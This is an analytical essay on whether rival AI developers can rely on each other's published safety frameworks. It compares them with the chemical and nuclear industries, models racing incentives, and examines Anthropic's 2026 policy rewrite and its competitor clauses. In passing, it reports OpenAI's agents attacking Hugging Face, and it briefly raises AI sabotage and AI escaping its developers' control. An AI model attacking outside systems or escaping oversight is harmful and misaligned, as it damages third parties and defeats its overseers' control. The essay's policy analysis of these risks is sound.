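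Suppose a model lets a skilled criminal break into ten companies in the time it used to take to break into one, but the criminal still has to direct each step. OpenAI could rate the model High, because it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, and add safeguards before release. It could also rate the model below High, because a person still runs the operation, and release it without those safeguards. The reviewer is fairly relaxed about the practical danger, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers, since someone would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could then withdraw the model. But that doesn't help a competitor predict OpenAI's decision.

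Finally, the company can rewrite its policy. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. Suppose a developer has promised to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders, and finds shortly before a release that it cannot. It can delay the model, or it can remove the requirement from its policy and release the model the same day. Anthropic narrowed its own standard on insiders in May 2025, for reasons a fair-minded reader might accept.

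An Anthropic employee concedes much of this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February 2026 revision. The employee writes that readers could easily think the company was committing itself irrevocably, although it had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments. By that account, a competitor that relied on the earlier promise to pause had misread the policy.

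AI developers were making promises they could freely revise before safety frameworks existed. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It formally withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified, but he objects that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment at any time and for any reason, and may face no consequences unless governments and the public are paying attention.

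Laws such as California's only partly address this objection. They penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but they help much less when the framework would allow either of two opposite decisions.

### A promise that nearly everyone makes

A commitment changes a rival's mind only to the extent that insincere companies are less likely to make it than sincere ones. Vague wording weakens the effect, because a company with no intention of slowing down can sign a vague promise while giving up almost nothing. Twenty companies accepted the Seoul commitments, but several never published the framework they had promised. Once the law requires the largest developers to publish frameworks, competitors can learn nothing about those developers' intentions from the fact that they published one, although they might still learn something from its contents.

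A shared standard could even leave outsiders knowing less than before. King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describes how such a standard can act as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders tell the careful ones from the careless. If all of them adopt the same code, they look alike. After an accident, a careless company can also cite its adoption of the code as evidence that it wasn't negligent. The effect is probably weaker in AI, because frameworks still differ on points that competitors can compare, such as whether a company has promised to halt development.

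Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists three hazards of self-regulation. Adverse selection means the worst performers have the most to gain from joining. Moral hazard means members can relax after joining because nobody sees how much effort they make. Free riding means a company enjoys the industry's improved reputation while others do the work.

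The wording of the 2023 White House commitments had the same weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. For example, companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams". A company could claim to have done this whether it gave such a team the power to stop a release or only a larger budget. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

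Frameworks could delay regulation if legislators believed the illusion. The chemical industry's trade association traces its origins to 1872, when its purpose was to protect members from harmful government rules, and King and Lenox note that such a body can defend its members by improving public perception of a problem instead of reducing the problem itself. Hashim similarly argued that Anthropic's draft federal bill could forestall stronger regulation. But the charge is hard to apply to AI frameworks in general, because so far they seem to have shaped regulation more than they have delayed it. The companies that made the White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and California later built its law around the frameworks.

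Other critics say that large developers promote safety rules because smaller competitors will struggle to follow them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that was damaging start-ups. The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to large companies, which weakens this charge. But a small company without a framework could still lose customers who expect one, and a large company can more easily pay staff to write and run one. If lobbying is the motive, a framework is evidence that the company cares about legislators and customers, but its rivals still would not know how it would treat a dangerous model.

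### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

If the critics are right, companies that join a voluntary scheme with no outside checks or penalties should behave no better than companies that stay out. The American chemical industry ran such a scheme for years, and its results can be measured.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association set up Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

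The programme had ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed activities for companies to carry out but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper or phasing out one solvent. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member company for failing to meet the requirements.

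To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the other companies served as the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

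Large and well-known companies were more likely to join. So were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business, as adverse selection would predict. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and in their simpler models members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between companies, but this method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it slowed their improvement.

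The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the programme, so the acceleration came from companies outside it. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If AI frameworks work the same way, they may do more to pressure companies that lack one than to change companies that have one.

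The study is limited to emissions and leaves out other parts of the programme, such as emergency planning and worker safety. Members may also have reported their pollution more accurately than non-members, and the statistical models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved. Cunningham's (1994) separate study for an Australian research council, in *Policing Pollution*, also identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

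### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies had faced a similar crisis ten years before the chemical companies acted. In 1979 an accident damaged a reactor's fuel at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations the same year. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant would harm them all.

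Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has stayed a member, and the institute now has 22 members. It describes its methods in its own part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators reviews or visits each plant. The team watches control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, compares the plant with shared standards and gives it an overall score from 1 to 5. It then presents the results to the company's chief executive. The institute expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

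Once a year, the institute also shows chief executives a ranking of the best and worst performers in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. The people in the room with an executive at the bottom of the list include those whose businesses his plant could ruin.

A poor score can also raise a company's insurance costs, because members have authorised the institute to send its reports to their collective insurer. Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons the institute works. If a company still does not respond, the institute can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

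The institute is backed by the federal regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, describe the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If the institute learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator hasn't reported it, the institute must make sure that the NRC finds out. King and Lenox also record two cases in which the institute chose to reveal its own assessment to the NRC, one of which ended in a shutdown order.

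The evidence of success in nuclear power is less rigorous than the evidence of failure in chemicals. The institute reports that plants perform at record levels and that industrial accident rates are near their lowest ever, but it is describing its own work. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout, which makes its effect hard to separate from the institute's.

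The nuclear scheme also differs from AI frameworks in what it makes public. The institute and its members keep plant reports confidential because staff speak more frankly to inspectors if outsiders won't see what they said. Operators inspect each other's plants, so they have grounds to trust one another without publishing much. AI developers publish their promises but rarely let a competitor see whether they kept them.

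### Which industry AI developers resemble

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 180 | 22 | Twelve with frameworks by December 2025 |
| Who sets the targets | Each company | The institute, together with the operators | Each company, within some legal limits |
| Who checks | The company itself | The institute's staff and people from other operators | Mostly the company itself, with some outside reviewers |
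| Who learns of a poor result | The association, if the company reports it | The company's chief executive, its peers and the insurer | Often only the company |
| What may follow | An offer of help | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, action by the regulator | Public criticism and, in some places, fines or lawsuits |

Like the chemical companies, AI developers set their own targets and do most of the checking themselves. They also compete hard. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation was easier for nuclear operators partly because government regulation limited competition between them. A nuclear operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not expect a rival to gain a lasting lead during those weeks.

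In other ways developers are closer to the nuclear operators. There are few of them, so a poor performer would be easy to identify if anyone published comparable scores, and an accident at one harms the others. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, scrutiny increased for other frontier developers as well as for OpenAI. But developers lack a common score, an insurer that charges more for a bad one, and an American regulator with standing authority over their models. The auditors that signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire might fill a small part of this gap.

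King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required members and non-members to report emissions of the same chemicals in the same way, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. An AI developer would have no comparable data to check whether competitors with safety frameworks are safer than those without them.

### What a published promise is still good for

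Defenders of frameworks can accept most of these criticisms and still think that publication helps, because it gives outsiders something to test. Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for public evidence on 16 companies. Without the text, they would have had no agreed standard to apply. But they counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its model weights well without disclosing it would have scored zero on that point. Publication also let critics compare the two versions of OpenAI's framework and notice that OpenAI had removed persuasion.

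Companies that judge themselves do not always judge in their own favour. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it also restricted its own work on the model, which is evidence of good faith. But competitors see such a decision only if the company announces it. If OpenAI had looked at similar results and quietly decided that they fell short of Critical, nobody outside the company would have known to question the decision.

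Defenders also reply that a company can tighten a vague first promise. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. OpenAI is rewriting its framework after the events of the summer, and the new text could be stricter or looser. Wang and colleagues found that a later set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse already followed some of their advice on making promises precise and checkable.

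By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to its reply to King and Lenox's research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited this research with a direct role in improving the programme. This is a good precedent for the defenders, since a weak public promise led to embarrassing measurements and then to stronger checks. But King's own conclusion is closer to the critics'. He finds that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

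The improvement also took about 13 years. Wildeford makes the same point about aviation, where airlines' voluntary safety practices took several decades to become the foundation of federal rules. He doubts that AI developers have that long, and notes that an industry can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. Even without a catastrophe, frontier developers lead each other by months, so a company deciding this year whether to hold back a model can't count on checks that its rivals might accept in the 2030s.

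## The case that restraint must depend on what rivals do

Even reliable checks would not be enough if a company gained by breaking its promise whatever its rivals did. In the earlier example with developers A and B, joint restraint was worth 4 to A, and rushing while B held back was worth 3. Suppose rushing while B holds back is worth 5 instead, perhaps because a few months' head start in automating research would give A a lasting lead.

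| Value to A | B holds | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4 | 0 |
| **A rushes** | 5 | 2 |

If A is certain that B will hold, it gets 5 by rushing and 4 by holding. If A is certain that B will rush, it gets 2 by rushing and 0 by holding. If B holds with probability p, A can expect 3p + 2 from rushing and 4p from holding, so rushing is better by 2 − p, which is always at least one point. B reasons in the same way, so both rush and get 2 each, although both could have had 4 by holding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which A does better by rushing even if it fully believes B's safety framework.

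A penalty can change A's choice when trust cannot. If a court or regulator penalizes rushing by more than one point, A does better by holding when it expects B to hold, so its trust in B matters again. If the penalty is more than two points, A does better by holding whatever B does.

Even without an outside enforcer, A and B can each make restraint conditional on the other's. Suppose they face the same choice with each new model, and each holds until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. If A rushes now, it gets 5 in this round and 2 in each later round, instead of 4 in every round. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A's expected total is 4/(1 − w) if it holds and 5 + 2w/(1 − w) if it rushes, so holding is at least as good if w is one-third or more.

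That result assumes B notices immediately. If B takes one extra round to find out, A collects 5 twice before B responds, and w has to be at least 58%. Conditional restraint therefore works only if rivals can see what the others are doing and expect to meet again, so it fails if A thinks its next model will settle the race.

### More rivals and better information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Luck determines each team's skill, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would ruin everyone.

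A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leading team is 0.3 ahead in skill. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up, compared with 0.35 (half of 0.7) for losing. The leader has to drop to 0.6 to remove the runner-up's incentive to overtake, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, the leader would have to drop to 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

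The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's equations give when enmity is 1. In the "equal" columns, the difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams counts for as much as the difference between full safety and none. In the other columns, skill counts for three times as much.

| Teams | Equal, nobody knows any team's skill | Equal, everyone knows every team's skill | Skill counts triple, nobody knows | Skill counts triple, everyone knows |
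|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 40% | 54% |

More teams make a close race more likely, and the leader in a close race can take few safety precautions without risking its lead. Knowing where the teams stand also reduces safety. A team that can see a rival just behind it cuts safety to stay ahead, but it has no particular rival to fear if it doesn't know its own position or anyone else's.

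This result challenges the expectation that openness reduces the pressure to race. But the teams in the model learn about one another's skill, and they cannot make conditional promises. A developer that publishes impressive test results and little about its safeguards gives competitors the kind of information that makes the modelled race more dangerous. Evidence about safeguards could have the opposite effect if competitors have promised to respond to it. The model also has a single winner and a single moment of danger, while real companies release AI systems every few months and can do harm without winning anything.

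### What Anthropic's earlier policy promised

Anthropic's safety framework is the best-documented attempt to make restraint conditional. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy set levels of safeguards for increasingly capable models, and Anthropic would pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

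The promise had always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and gave the example of a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the existing danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

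### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

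Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests had not produced the clear warnings it had hoped for. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was ambiguous. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Finally, Anthropic doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that describes the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible".

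Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this option because loose definitions would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it removed the general promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards, along with the higher levels of its safeguards scale. It also dropped a duty to publish a positive case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

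The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic removed a duty just before it would have had to perform it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross that threshold for automated research, but it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult. The dates also fit Anthropic's own explanation, that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. It had also already agreed to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

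Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its existing protections or improve them | Make a strong argument that misuse or theft of the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely |
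| Helping expert teams to make new kinds of weapon | Apply the existing protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against most state operations |
| Working with wide access in sensitive settings, where a model could commit sabotage | Publish the model's abilities and tendencies, and how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that the model won't carry out such sabotage |
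| Automating research | Pursue ambitious security projects, record and analyse critical development work, and test the model's alignment | Protect against the most capable states and against insiders, including the chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage but doesn't guarantee it. For the other two abilities, its own plan can fall well short of what it thinks the industry needs to keep the risk low.

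Anthropic may consider the danger from the whole industry high and still justify going ahead, partly with the collective action argument that other models already create much of that danger. If it does, it must openly explain the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the excuse more embarrassing to use, but Anthropic can still use it.

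GovAI points out that the rewrite also reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will add more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors, because it would then keep the weaker safeguards, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the strong ones.

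### Anthropic's three clauses on competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains three competitor clauses, which tie Anthropic's duties to what its rivals do. Anthropic describes them as "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects to often lack the information to know whether they apply. In those cases it will use its best judgement.

The lead clause applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In version 3.0, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

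To apply this clause, Anthropic has to know about its competitors' unreleased models, and it has no duty to delay if the evidence is unclear. The terms "soon" and "significant" are undefined. The lead clause contains Anthropic's most demanding promise, but it may seldom apply because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also gives competitors no incentive to be careful, because Anthropic no longer has to delay once a competitor catches up, however careful that competitor was.

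**The matching clause** applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is about to have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.

The matching clause rewards restraint, since careful competitors can together oblige Anthropic to be as careful as they are. But the obligation lapses if even one competitor is careless or merely secretive. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind both give Anthropic convincing evidence that they are being careful, while a third company with an equally capable model refuses to share any. Anthropic would then have no obligation to match the first two.

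The matching clause also leaves open who should act first. If every developer adopted it and waited for evidence from the others, they could all comply without having to slow down. Anthropic partly addresses this by stating that it intends to invest in clear demonstrations of its own safety. That intention is separate from the clause, which would achieve little without it.

The upgrade clause has no capability threshold, so it can apply to current models. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay a model to do so. GovAI values this clause and encourages other companies to copy it. The clause should help cheap improvements spread, such as a better filter for dangerous requests. It does much less for expensive safeguards, which a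 company under competitive pressure is most likely to skip.

Anthropic's management decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough for any of these clauses. A competitor that thinks it has shown enough cannot appeal.

The three clauses are unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known text. But Anthropic has changed what triggers the lead and matching clauses, because "highly capable" now refers to its revised threshold for automated research. Since April, Anthropic has also stated in the introduction to the clauses that it can pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. It described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause.

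The lead clause may have become relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic, based on what it expected from future models, decided that it had met the research threshold. If it expected one of those models imminently, it would have satisfied the first half of the clause, but it would still have needed clear evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others were not close behind. Amodei did not present that month's delay in training as a duty under the policy. According to The Straits Times, he said Anthropic had acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

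Anthropic is also considering the speed of research separately from the safeguards on any one model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on this. The framework could fill a gap in the competitor clauses, which compare how well companies contain risk but set no common limit on how fast they develop AI.

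### How other developers' clauses compare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause similar to Anthropic's old exception. If another developer releases or develops a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

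These conditions limit how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least careful rival. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100 and OpenAI scored 80 when a rival released a similar model with a score of 50. OpenAI could drop to 55 and still be more protective than the rival. If another company then released a model at 30, OpenAI could drop to 35, provided it judged that the overall risk would barely change. That judgement becomes easier each time, because the less careful company has already created most of the danger.

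Google DeepMind's clause is broader and less precise. Its Frontier Safety Framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they benefit society much less unless every relevant developer applies them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This wording dates from February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic was not the first leading developer to treat strong safeguards as a collective task.

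Meta, by contrast, uses a "uniquely enable" test that depends on what help is already available elsewhere. One company's careless release can therefore make Meta's next model look less dangerous. To apply the test, Meta has to know what rival models can do, which it can learn by testing the public ones. It doesn't need to know how well rivals protect their models.

| Clause | What the developer must know about rivals | Who decides | Effect of rivals' restraint |
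|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lead | Whether any rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic's management | None, because only rivals' progress counts |
| Anthropic, matching | Whether every relevant rival can show that its risks are contained | Anthropic's management | Anthropic must be at least as careful |
| Anthropic, upgrade | Whether a rival's safeguard is better, and what it costs | Anthropic's management | Anthropic must try to match it, without necessarily delaying |
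| OpenAI | Whether a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI's management, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI has no grounds to relax |
| Google DeepMind | Whether relevant developers adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind's management | Google DeepMind may adopt more |
| Meta | What other available models and tools can do | Meta's management | Meta's own model is more likely to count as dangerous |

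Only Anthropic promises to do more because its rivals have done more. OpenAI and Meta give rivals a weaker incentive, since a rival's care only removes an excuse for them to do less. OpenAI has an advantage over Anthropic when information is scarce, because it keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them. Combining the two approaches would be stronger than using either alone. A developer could keep strong safeguards by default, relax them only after confirming that a rival lacks them, and strengthen them when rivals strengthen theirs.

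### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky, who helped invent these frameworks in 2023, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and defends it. He argues that rigid commitments are risky because a company makes them before it knows what will be sensible. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could have forced a pause. He thinks protecting models against the most capable states would have meant stopping development, possibly for years, and that Anthropic should not stop alone.

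Karnofsky also disputes that the current race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer joint restraint to a race. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity that might help them raise money and recruit. He suggests that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. If so, Anthropic would have more influence by staying ahead and offering to slow down together than by stopping and hoping others follow.

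Karnofsky regards the competitor clauses as a signal of Anthropic's intentions that does not by itself solve the coordination problem. He rejects a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence about its competitors' safeguards, because a company can rarely obtain such evidence. He does think Anthropic could be right to pause alone in some circumstances, and he has written a private document about what those might be. The document can't reassure competitors, because they haven't read it.

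thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its earlier commitments. He still considers them broken promises, because people had relied on them and the company had benefited from that trust. Under the old exception, Anthropic could relax only after another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. As he reads the new policy, Anthropic is willing to be the first to cross a threshold, even if the danger it adds is not small.

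His best evidence is what Anthropic's employees told people. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where researchers discuss AI safety, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

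GovAI's two authors began with a negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They prefer an open change of policy to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, falling behind its competitors, or it could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate how much danger its own model added. But they think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports and goals.

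GovAI also argues that if only collective action can keep the risk low, as Anthropic reasons, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. GovAI says the company could also have made more promises that are easy to keep, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring a board vote before it deploys its most capable models.

The text of the old policy supports Anthropic's right to change it, but thezvi has the better case on what the company led people to expect. For a competitor, it is more useful to predict what Anthropic will do. The rewrite is evidence that Anthropic will withdraw a promise before keeping it does the company serious harm, and that it will announce the withdrawal, which gives competitors time to adjust. GovAI's analysis had already judged that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so informed competitors may have lost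 less reassurance than the argument about broken promises suggests.

A conditional promise is easier to believe than an unconditional one, because keeping it is less likely to ruin the company. But competitors who never see the conditions met learn little about whether Anthropic would keep its promise.

thezvi named a test of his own pessimism. If Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model and, as Scripps News reported, paused the general release of new advanced models. Six weeks is short for an extended pause, but Amodei has said that Anthropic will lengthen the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. thezvi remains unpersuaded by the company's broader strategy, and writes that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and at other times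 does not.

### Whether competition with China rules out restraint

Some people oppose slowing down even if every American company would agree to it, because Chinese developers might continue. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, makes a detailed version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI that greatly exceeds human abilities to give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage, so if China built it first, the harm to the United States could go far beyond lost business. He also argues that a lead makes caution possible, because a country that is two years ahead can use some of that time for safety, while one that is only two months ahead would risk losing its lead if it stopped.

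This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's lead clause, applied to countries. It also exposes a weakness in the matching clause, which covers every competitor with a highly capable model and makes no exception for foreign ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. If that counts as "soon", a single Chinese company that kept its safety work secret could release Anthropic from its duty to match careful American rivals.

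Some people who favour racing give reasons other than China. An AI safety researcher known as davidad, whom thezvi quotes, thought in 2024 that voluntary slowdowns might lead to an agreement among many countries. By 2026 he no longer considered this plausible and saw racing as the best way to make AI turn out well for most people. Samuel Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, agreed that the time for voluntary slowdowns had passed.

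One reply is that racing can also help China. Each hurried American release gives Chinese developers more model outputs to learn from. Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would have the whole model. Aschenbrenner shares this concern and wants American developers to improve security urgently. But security takes staff and time away from building the next model, so even someone whose only goal is to stay ahead of China has a reason to accept some delay.

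Fast development also creates dangers that don't depend on which country wins, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An AI system that its American developer could not control might do great damage to the United States even if China were not involved. A country close to a decisive advantage would also alarm its rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state facing such a threat would sabotage the other side's AI projects with cyberattacks or even attacks on data centres.

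How persuasive these replies are depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be for China to develop very powerful AI first. Suppose that, to the United States, a disaster is worth 0, and safely developing very powerful AI is worth 100 if an American developer does it first and v if a Chinese developer does. The probabilities below are invented.

| American choice | Chance that an American developer is first | Chance of disaster if it is | Chance of disaster if a Chinese developer is first | Average value to the United States |
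|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60% | 5% | 20% | 57 + 0.32v |
| Rush | 90% | 20% | 20% | 72 + 0.08v |

Holding is better if v is more than 62.5. Someone who puts v at 20 would rush, and someone who puts it at 80 would hold, even if they agree about every risk in the table. If rushing made the American chance of disaster 40% instead of 20%, the value of rushing would fall to 54 + 0.08v, and holding would be better even for someone who puts v at 0. The case for racing therefore depends on both a strong dislike of a Chinese victory and a fairly small extra danger from haste.

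Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that supporters of a race can't consistently assume this. If very powerful AI would bring a decisive military advantage, then racing to build it makes war between the great powers more likely, because the losing side has a strong reason to strike first. The AI could also escape its developers' control, or let whoever commands it override democratic government at home. On this view, winning alone is worth less to the United States than joint restraint, so the contest is an assurance game, though it looks like a prisoner's dilemma. American restraint would then depend on whether each government could be convinced that the other would hold back too, which the official talks begun in 2026 have not settled.

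## Whether developers have kept their commitments

A rival deciding how far to trust a developer would want a long record of the developer keeping promises even when that put it at a disadvantage. Companies have had frameworks only since 2023, so the record is short, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The record is also easy to misread. A company breaches a commitment if it does something that the text in force forbids, but the frameworks allow it to change the text first, which counts as a revision. In many other cases, nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied.

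### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of whether companies had kept the eight commitments first made to the White House in 2023. They assessed 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions each. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the study stopped collecting evidence.

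Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The 22.9% figure is too high, because 11 zeros and five scores of at most two-thirds cannot average more than 21%.

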